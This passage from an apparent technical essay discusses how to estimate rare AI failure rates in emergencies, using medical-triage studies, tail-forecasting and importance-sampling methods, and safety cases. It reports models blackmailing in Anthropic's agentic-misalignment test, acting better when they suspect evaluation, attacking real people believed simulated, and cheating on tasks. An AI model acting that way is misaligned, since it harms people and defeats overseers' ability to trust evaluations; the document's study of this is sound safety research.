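If emergencies were exchangeable with the rest of the record, k would be 1. Three things can change that. Emergencies may be harder for the assistant or scarcer in its training data, which usually raises k. Users and the people around them may behave differently in emergencies, which can raise or lower k. The assistant may also recognise an emergency and behave differently because of it, which lowers k if it is more cautious and raises k if the stakes themselves prompt bad behaviour.

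### Harder and rarer inputs

ChatGPT Health is a consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine, tested whether it sends people to the right level of care. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. The researchers ran each of the 60 texts under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's misleading opinion of the symptoms. That gave 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct urgency on a four-level scale, and half the texts had a single correct level:

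| Correct advice | Responses | Wrong level | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 64.8% | impossible |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 7.0% | at most 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 23.1% | about 1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 51.6% | 51.6% |

(The 1% is an inference. The paper's comparison of Black and white patients implies 35 under-triaged responses in the bottom two rows together, and 33 of them were emergencies.)

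ChatGPT Health therefore under-triaged emergencies about 40 times as often as it under-triaged the next most urgent cases. But the 64 emergency responses came from only two scenarios. It under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such errors in 128 responses. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate was 17%. Because responses to the same scenario mostly agreed, the data are closer to 6 independent observations than to 192. They are good evidence that some emergencies are far more failure-prone than milder cases, but they are too few to estimate the average rate across emergencies well.

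The asthma responses may help explain the errors. ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then gave reasons why it did not prove immediate danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model handles classic presentations well but makes mistakes when the urgency depends on how the illness is likely to progress. They also suspect that it tends to choose levels near the middle of the scale, perhaps because training data contain few extreme cases. That tendency would produce errors at both ends of the table, even if emergencies were no harder to assess medically. The researchers made the model choose one level, so it might have done better or worse in an open conversation.

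Severity doesn't always matter this much. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages* (2024), ChatGPT sorted 150 invented patient messages to kidney specialists by urgency, with 50 at each of three levels. It correctly classified 46 of the most urgent messages and 49 of the least urgent. On a second run, it correctly classified 49 of the most urgent and 46 of the least urgent.

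### Frightened users and unclear symptoms

The triage study used tidy descriptions written by clinicians. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that real users leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice, citing a randomised study of the public by Bean and colleagues. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on both studies, Ranji argues that these systems should be judged by their performance in real-world triage, and that human clinicians currently do better there.

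When a user leaves out a symptom, the assistant is more likely to give a wrong answer, which raises k. If clinicians grade only the assistant's words, the failure rate doesn't change when a user misapplies a correct answer, which increases the harm, or when a relative ignores bad advice and phones an ambulance, which reduces it.

Other people's opinions can also affect the answers. In cases where two adjacent levels were both reasonable, adding a misleading opinion raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. With and without the opinion combined, 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. The opinions had no significant effect in cases with one correct answer.

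Better information, such as blood results typed in by a nurse, may not lower k. Objective findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, but it under-triaged emergencies in 56% of responses with the findings and 47% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Users probably affect the failure rate most through which emergencies they bring to the assistant. Someone with an obvious stroke is likely to call an ambulance, while someone whose asthma is slowly getting worse may ask a chatbot first. If three-quarters of the emergencies that users bring resemble the asthma and diabetes scenarios, and the rest resemble the textbook ones, the under-triage rates above imply an average of 39%, not 17%. Nobody has measured that mix for the six scenarios, but a test set full of textbook emergencies could easily give too low a rate.

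### When the system recognises the stakes

An assistant that recognises danger can lower k by being cautious. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with the online symptom checker of the UK's National Health Service. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the symptom checker referred one of them, a sudden and dangerous form of glaucoma, to a nurse's phone call. Both chatbots also rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. If a failure means any wrong level of care, this caution lowers the emergency failure rate and raises the ordinary one, both of which lower k. Five correct answers are weak evidence, however, because they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

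This kind of caution works only when the system recognizes that the stakes are high. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 such texts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the text gave only the symptoms, and in none of the 16 after the researchers added normal test results.

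A model may also consider whether the situation is real. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 managed email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that day, and that he was having an affair. The researchers told the model to deliberate first about whether it was in a test or in real use, and ran the scenario 500 times:

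| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| No verdict | 13.8% | not reported |

The blackmail rate was more than eight times as high when the model wrote that the situation was real. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make blackmail likely and had closed off the alternatives, so the 55% figure doesn't predict the rate in real offices. The comparison also wasn't randomised, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote about them, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

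An experimenter can avoid the sorting problem by controlling the label. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one environment, and the line may have worked partly as a hint to behave. Still, the difference between the two versions suggests that a correction for test awareness measured on one release can be out of date by the next.

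### Staged emergencies as a third class

A developer with too few real emergencies to study will usually stage some. If the model can detect the staging, these cases form a third class, separate from both ordinary use and real emergencies. Their content resembles that of real emergencies, but the results also reflect any change in the model's behavior caused by signs of a test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and neither has to change what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits, which used tools for reading the model's internal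 states. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, and an assessor would need both to correct a failure rate.

Opus 4 blackmailed in 18.6% of the 431 runs in which it gave a verdict on whether it was in a test. Suppose a later model, like Opus 4, blackmails in 6.5% of runs when it concludes that it is in a test and 55.1% when it concludes that the situation is real, but it concludes that it is in a test 96% of the time. The measured blackmail rate would fall to 8.4%, less than half of Opus 4's, although the model's behaviour in situations it takes to be real had not improved.

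The bias can also run the other way, because a model that thinks nobody real is involved may behave worse than it otherwise would. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had no part in the institute's test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

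Keeping only the runs with no sign of suspicion is a partial remedy, and it can discard most of the data. Suppose the maker stages 3,000 emergencies and the assistant handles them all correctly. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in staged emergencies is 0.1%. If the assistant showed suspicion in 96% of them, only 120 remain, and the bound from those is about 2.5%, worse than the 1.5% from the 200 real conversations. The assistant may also have suspected a test in some of the remaining runs without showing it. In later work, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentioned an evaluation, and warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

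How much of this applies to medical advice depends on why the assistant fails. If the model lacks the medical knowledge it needs, recognising a test won't help. Recognising a test matters more for failures of conduct, such as taking a shortcut or hiding a mistake, where the model could have done otherwise. ChatGPT Health's dismissal of a warning sign in the asthma patient could be a failure of knowledge or of conduct.

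### Why more ordinary data doesn't narrow the factor

The assistant's ordinary failure rate is 0.1%. A larger record of ordinary conversations would make that figure more precise but would not improve the estimate of k. The probability of seeing 1,000 failures in a million ordinary conversations depends only on the ordinary rate, so k does not appear in the likelihood. Under Bayes' theorem, the distribution for k therefore stays the same unless the assessor already believed that k and the ordinary rate were connected.

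Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that k lies between one-tenth and 10, with 1 as the middle value and a normal distribution for its logarithm. On the logarithmic scale the uncertainties combine simply:

variance of ln(emergency rate) = variance of ln(ordinary rate) + variance of ln(k)

The variance of ln(ordinary rate) is about 1 divided by the number of failures. The variance of ln(k) is (ln 10 / 1.96)², or 1.38, regardless of the number of ordinary conversations.

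| Ordinary conversations | Failures | 95% interval, ordinary rate | 95% interval, emergency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.054% to 0.19% | 0.009% to 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% | 0.010% to 1.0% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.099% to 0.101% | 0.010% to 1.0% |

Ten thousand times as much data narrows the interval for the ordinary failure rate to almost nothing but hardly changes the interval for the emergency failure rate. After the first few thousand conversations, nearly all the uncertainty about the emergency rate comes from uncertainty about k.

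Graded emergencies give evidence about k, but even 200 without a failure would only put k below about 15. They are also the only data that could make a robust prior stop borrowing from the ordinary record.

The maker could split k into factors for difficulty, users and recognition. Staged cases can measure difficulty, trials with members of the public can measure the effect of users, and randomised labels like peralice's can measure recognition. But if the maker knew each factor to within a multiple of 3 either way, and the errors were independent, it would know k only to within a multiple of 6.7. A staged test also measures difficulty and test awareness together, so its failure rate alone can't separate them.

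### What could justify some transfer

One argument for relying on the ordinary record is that the same model produces every answer. If it tends to overlook the word "not" or misread a dose in messages about a rash, it will probably do so in messages about chest pain too. This makes it plausible that the two failure rates are connected, and less plausible that k is in the thousands for failures of that kind.

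The same network can still behave differently when the stakes change. In Anthropic's control runs, which removed the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, Opus 4 never blackmailed anyone. In the full scenario, without the instruction to consider whether it was a test, Opus 4 did so 96% of the time. Even a million control runs would not have revealed that rate. The asthma responses suggest that behaviour can also carry over in part, since knowledge of the warning sign carried over to the emergency without the decision to act on it.

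Evidence that results transfer would therefore have to concern the step that fails. Clinicians could sort failures by cause and check whether the causes of ordinary failures also account for the emergency ones. If the maker fixed one of those causes and both failure rates fell in proportion, the evidence would be stronger because it came from an intervention. If the system behaved the same when labels were randomised, that would support applying results from staged cases to real ones.

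Researchers can also examine the model's internal features. If the same features drive the advice about rashes and about chest pain, and altering them changes both kinds of answer in the same way, the two probably share a mechanism. Finding no signs of test awareness, or signs that don't affect the advice, would also help. The model's own explanations are a poor substitute for this evidence, given the invalid reasons that Mythos 5 offered. However, a developer can check only for the features it knows to look for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

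The most direct evidence would be past measurements of k. Suppose the maker had measured k for 12 earlier versions and similar products, and found a typical value of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in its natural logarithm. If the new version is exchangeable with those 12, the 95% prediction interval for its emergency failure rate is roughly 0.1% to 0.9%. The ordinary record does help here, because it supplies the 0.1% that the maker multiplies by k. But measuring k to within about 40% for one version takes around 30 emergency failures, so at a failure rate of 0.3% the maker would have to grade 10,000 emergencies per version.

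## Extrapolating to failures not yet observed

Grading 10,000 emergencies per version is expensive, and so many are needed partly because each graded conversation gives only one of two results, failure or success. But the assistant's answers to the same message vary, so each message has its own probability of getting a bad answer. Two messages that have had only good answers so far might have failure probabilities of 1 in a billion and 1 in 50. These probabilities are informative even when nobody has seen a failure, and the highest ones in a small sample give some idea of the highest in a much larger one.

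### Forecasting the worst of many messages

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. The method works as follows:

1. Draw m queries from the distribution expected in service, and estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each one.
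2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. The highest marks the top 1/m of queries, the second-highest the top 2/m, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

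(The published formula has −b where the algebra gives +b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S is roughly a straight line at high scores.

Suppose the maker runs each of its 200 emergency messages many thousands of times. The worst message draws a wrong answer 1% of the time and the tenth-worst 0.1%, so running each message once would probably have produced no failures. A line through just these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −13.97:

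| Number of messages | Score of the worst | Failure probability of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (observed) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 200 (observed) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 2,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 20,000 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 200,000 | −0.31 | 26% |

The next 20,000 emergencies may well include a message that the assistant gets wrong about one time in eight. That is the forecast failure rate for that single message, not for emergencies in general. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries runs once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i fails. This chance can be high even if every pᵢ is small.

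### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mainly tested their forecasts on queries asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation of up to almost three orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

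The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, so typical queries are evidently a poor guide to the worst ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. Bad medical advice has no fixed wording, so the maker would have to generate and grade many answers to each message. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, generating 100 to 500 answers per query and grading them with a keyword search. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

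In every test, the small and large sets of queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but did not test what happens when the mix of queries changes.

### When the sample misses a kind of message

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the forecast's errors come from. Measured in scores, the difference between the forecast and the actual worst case is

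forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder.

- The rank term comes from chance in the highest scores, which affects both the fitted line and the actual worst case. Its average is positive for almost any realistic choice of sample size, so forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer direction.
- The curvature term appears when the true tail bends away from the line. The forecast is too high if the tail is thinner than the line implies and too low if it is thicker.
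- The occupancy term appears when a rare kind of input with a high failure risk occurs in service but not in the sample. It makes the forecast too low.
- The remainder is small for well-behaved tails but can be large for others, such as those with a hard upper limit.

ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds on average, so even with a perfect forecast, the worst of n queries will exceed that score about 63% of the time.

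Emergencies could easily produce an occupancy error. If they make up 1 in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 conversations would contain about ten. In a sample with no emergencies, the ten highest scores would all come from rashes, colds and other ordinary matters. The line might fit those scores perfectly, and the forecast might be right about the worst ordinary message among 100,000, but the forecast would contain no information about chest pain.

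This is a reference class error. The maker would be measuring the tail of one class and applying the result to a wider class that includes something different. A good fit can't rule this out, because it only shows that the line describes the messages in the sample.

Sampling only emergencies would solve the problem at that level, but it can recur among different types of emergency. ChatGPT Health, for example, did well on textbook emergencies but usually under-triaged the asthma attack. A sample without slowly worsening asthma could give a low forecast of the failure rate, however many times the maker ran each message.

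### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. Their "forecastability loss" is a weighted sum of squared forecast errors:

loss = Σ wⱼ × (forecast of the j-th highest score − actual j-th highest score)²

Each training step randomly splits a pool of inputs into a small set for fitting the line and a large set for checking it, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

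Used alone, this loss can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In an illustrative run, a language model held a secret password and was given various prompts designed to extract it. Before training, the line predicted that the worst prompt would succeed about 35% of the time, but the true figure was 93%. After training, the predicted and true figures were both about 98%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any update that would raise the risk on an input, and penalise drift from the model's original behaviour.

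They tested the full method in two settings, each with a rare and dangerous kind of input that the small set would usually miss. In the password game, the rare inputs were prompts that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password. The full method cut the squared forecast error for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60, while ordinary training against leaks and a simple correction to the forecasts each cut it by a factor of less than 20.

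The other setting was a small grid in which a program had to reach a goal. About 0.15% of layouts were full of traps and the rest had none, so the small set contained an average of 0.15 trap layouts and the large set about three. The new loss reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training did. With the simple correction added, the reduction was 52-fold for the new loss and 26-fold for ordinary training. The program's worst result also improved in this setting.

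Both training pools included the rare kind of input. The tests used new passwords and layouts, but no new kind of danger. A developer could use this method for emergencies once it had collected examples of them, but the experiments don't show that the method would help with an emergency nobody had thought to include.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

All of these forecasts need a failure probability for each message, and measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes hundreds of thousands of answers. Importance sampling can greatly reduce that number. The maker generates answers from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight equal to its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. For k answers, the estimate is

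(1/k) × the sum of the weights of the answers that fail.

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, so the maker can calculate the weights without knowing the overall failure rate. Suppose the assistant can fail on a chest-pain message in two ways:

| Wrong answer | Real assistant | Altered version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's probably indigestion" | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 |
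| "Take a relative's heart tablets" | 0.03% | 0.01% | 3 |

If the first error were the only one, 500 answers from the altered version would include about 100 failures, giving the correct estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. Its typical error would be about 9% of that value. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

Counting both errors, the true rate is 0.04%. The altered version rarely gives the second answer, so 95% of the time that answer won't appear among the 500, and the estimate will be about 0.01%, a quarter of the true rate. If the second answer appears once, it adds 3/500 and raises the estimate to 0.61%, about 15 times the true rate. The method is correct on average over many runs, but almost every individual run gives a misleading result.

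Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built altered versions of models by adding a vector to their internal activations to push them toward unsafe answers. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000.

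They also found that a harmless rewording can greatly change the failure probability. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting how often the model would fail across the wordings real people might use.

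Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Their result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of known requests but much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

### Rare inputs to a fixed model

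In the chest-pain example, the message stays the same and the answer varies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which the inputs vary and each input always gets the same answer. They defined low-probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a formally specified distribution.

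Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events in small language models. The events had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton ran the model about 4 billion times to find the true rates, while each method could run it only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that cause the event, gave the best estimates.

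A search can fail if the dangerous inputs are very hard to find, so Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the reasoning with a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, the estimated probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too low for any search to find such an event. But this estimate assumes that the features are independent. If one situation activates all 20, the true probability could be close to the probability of that situation.

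### Failures that the altered model misses

Two papers from October 2026 try to make sampling more reliable. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) considers models that developers have trained further to avoid some failure. This training changes the probability of each possible next word. ALE reverses that change and continues past the original model until failures are common.

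In the main example, the model should compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. At 4.5 steps past the original model, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, a rate of 12%. The word probabilities in those failures give the slope s, which is how much the logarithm of the failure rate changes with each step. The estimate for the trained model, 5.5 steps away, is then 12% × exp(−5.5s). This also extrapolates along a straight line, but across altered versions of the model instead of across queries.

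Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates, the lowest of which were a few in 100,000. The problem in the chest-pain table remains, because on longer programs the altered model sometimes failed in different ways from the real one. In the three cases with the least overlap between the two models' failures, reweighting the same answers by importance sampling gave estimates about 77 times too low, 11 times too high and 24 times too low. The slope method's estimates were close in two of these cases and about eight times too low in the third. When the overlap was nearly complete, reweighting was usually better. Reichherzer and colleagues could measure the overlap only because they had already counted the real failures, so an evaluator without those counts wouldn't know which case applied.

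*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses partly written answers, copies those that seem headed for failure, and drops some of the others, all without altering the model. Suppose the assistant has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%, and two look worrying. The method might replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 2%, so each copy carries 0.04%. If five of the copies end in failure and no other answer does, the estimate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

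This estimate is correct on average no matter how the method chooses which answers to copy, but a poor choice makes it very noisy. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, using the model's internal activations to help choose was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Choosing at random was less efficient than direct sampling and gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Even with the activations, the estimates varied between runs by more than the rate being estimated.

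Because every answer comes from the original model, the answers can be reused if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, their activation-based estimates stayed within about 2% of the correct rate, while estimates from two methods that alter the sampling were about 60% too low. The assistant's maker might need to reuse answers this way if clinicians decided after the test that advice to see a doctor tomorrow should also count as a failure.

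### When underestimates cost more

Choosing between these methods requires some way to score their errors. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate:

loss = true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, nearly five times the loss of 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and methods that search for failing inputs often return zero for the rarest events.

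Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, generalise this loss so that the user can set how heavily it penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the loss is the integral from q to p of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α, where the small constant ε keeps it finite at zero. At α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor incur about the same penalty, and a higher α increases the relative penalty for underestimates.

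The best method can depend on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When the penalties were roughly equal, Parulekar and Liu's method, which searches through the model's activations, was best on two of three small models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, it did worse than Wu and Hilton's main activation method, which tends to overestimate. Underestimates are usually worse in emergencies, so the maker might reasonably prefer the less accurate method for them. However, this scoring requires events whose true rates are already known, and a method that overestimates for those events may not do so for chest pain.

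### Which inputs the rate describes

Every method here estimates something about a specified set or distribution of inputs. The Alignment Research Center warns that, if conditions change, such estimates "might be highly uninformative" about how often a system fails in practice. None of the calculations can show whether the chosen distribution includes the high-stakes condition or represents it realistically. Even replayed production traffic would consist almost entirely of ordinary use.

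Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least some probability. This could help with failures that are extremely rare overall, because the failure rate in any condition is at most the overall rate divided by that condition's share of inputs. Suppose emergencies make up 1 in 10,000 inputs in the wide distribution, and the maker estimates that the assistant recommends a lethal dose for 1 in 100 million inputs. The rate in emergencies would then be at most 1 in 10,000. Establishing the overall rate by direct sampling would take hundreds of millions of trials without a failure.

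The bound holds only if the estimate of the overall failure rate includes failures that occur in emergencies. If the method misses them, the estimate will be too low, and dividing it by the emergency share will give a number that looks like a guaranteed upper bound but may not be one.

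## What a safety case must say about its reference class

A hospital deciding whether patients may use the assistant in emergencies needs to see both a failure rate and the reasoning behind it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the maker writes one, the choice of reference class becomes a step in the argument that reviewers can challenge.

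### Writing out the claim

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, an argument that the evidence supports the claim, and a list of defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might be wrong. The maker wants to claim that the assistant fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The maker's evidence is the 200 graded emergencies, with no failures, and the million conversations, with 1,000 failures. One possible defeater is that clinicians saw only emergencies in which the patient stayed until the end of the conversation.

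For Bloomfield and Rushby, assurance means justifying a claim so well that later experience will very probably bear it out. The claim therefore has to be one that later experience could contradict, and "fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies" is too vague for that. A testable version might be: "From January to June, version 4 of the assistant will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in which an adult has a condition that needs treatment within the hour, as judged by two clinicians." It rests on four subclaims:

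1. The maker can tell which conversations belong to the class.
2. Ordinary conversations are relevant to emergencies.
3. They deserve a stated amount of weight.
4. Certain results would show that the ordinary record doesn't carry over, and the maker has named them in advance.

The first subclaim is hard to support if the assistant itself labels the emergencies. Suppose that out of 1,000 real emergencies, it recognises 970 and handles them all correctly, but mistakes the other 30 for minor complaints and tells those patients to rest. The failure rate is zero among the labelled emergencies and 3% among the real ones. The label therefore has to come from a source other than the assistant, such as the eventual diagnosis.

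The class also needs limits on dates, versions and users. Anthropic (2025) limited its pilot report on sabotage by its own models to the risk in early summer 2025. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 should have kept the 2025 condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would make the argument about sabotage there much weaker.

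Under the IEC 61508 standard, the ordinary record would not count as relevant evidence, because ordinary conditions differ from emergencies. A maker that disagrees has to argue that the same causes produce failures in both. The weight given to the ordinary record is easiest to understand as an equivalent number of graded emergency conversations, which is about 1,000 when the credibility constant, K, is 998.

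For the fourth subclaim, the maker could agree to withdraw the claim if the next 200 emergencies include two or more failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, that would happen less than 2% of the time. But an assistant that fails in 1% of emergencies would still pass about 40% of the time, so the maker would have to keep grading after those 200.

### The same record under five assumptions

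A sensitivity table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes. The figures below are 95% upper bounds on the emergency failure rate.

| Use of the ordinary record | No failures in 200 | 2 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Partial pooling, K = 9 | 0.001% | 2.3% |
| Partial pooling, K = 998 | 0.25% | 0.52% |
| Partial pooling, K = 998, with emergencies expected to be ten times worse | 1.3% | 1.5% |
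| Full pooling | 0.105% | 0.106% |

(The first and last rows are classical bounds and the others are 95th percentiles of a posterior, so they don't mean quite the same thing.)

With a clean record, only the second row supports the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. It is also the least trustworthy row, because its low figure comes from assuming that most kinds of conversation almost never fail. Even full pooling slightly misses that threshold, because the assistant fails in 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations and pooling with that record can't show that it does better in emergencies.

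Suppose the hospital would accept 1 in 200 instead. With the same 200 clean conversations, the assistant misses this limit with no pooling and meets it with full pooling. It also meets the limit with K = 998, but not if the maker expects emergencies to be ten times worse. The hospital's decision then depends entirely on the subclaims about relevance and weight.

Reviewers can also find the point at which the decision changes, which gives them and the maker something specific to argue about. With K = 998 and a clean record, the 1-in-200 claim holds only if the maker expects conditions like emergencies to have a failure rate below about 0.28%, or 2.8 times the ordinary rate. ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate differed fortyfold between emergencies and the next most urgent cases. That result came from only two emergency scenarios, but it suggests that a maker would need good evidence for a ratio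 below 2.8.

### How Anthropic argues from earlier models

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers eight ways the model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". According to the news site SOFX, it based much of its confidence on the model's similarity to earlier models that many people had used without signs of such behaviour. The reference class was therefore the record of earlier models, along with simulated tests and monitored pilot use of the new one.

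METR agreed with the conclusion but found parts of the argument weak. It thought scale and training might have changed so much since Claude Opus 4.5 that the model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, although its set-up and its checks for cheating differed between the two. METR also expected Opus 4.6 to recognise the simulated tests as artificial. Anthropic had not said what frequency of misaligned behaviour would count against its case.

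METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability. This evidence is also borrowed, but it is fairly good evidence about capability, since many users were trying to get the most out of the model. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because several of the eight routes involve Anthropic's own research and training data, which public users don't touch.

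Some of the evidence about capability came from a staff survey. Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Even without that problem, a result of 0 out of 16 is compatible with 17% of a larger staff holding the opposite view.

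METR (2026) raised similar objections to Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

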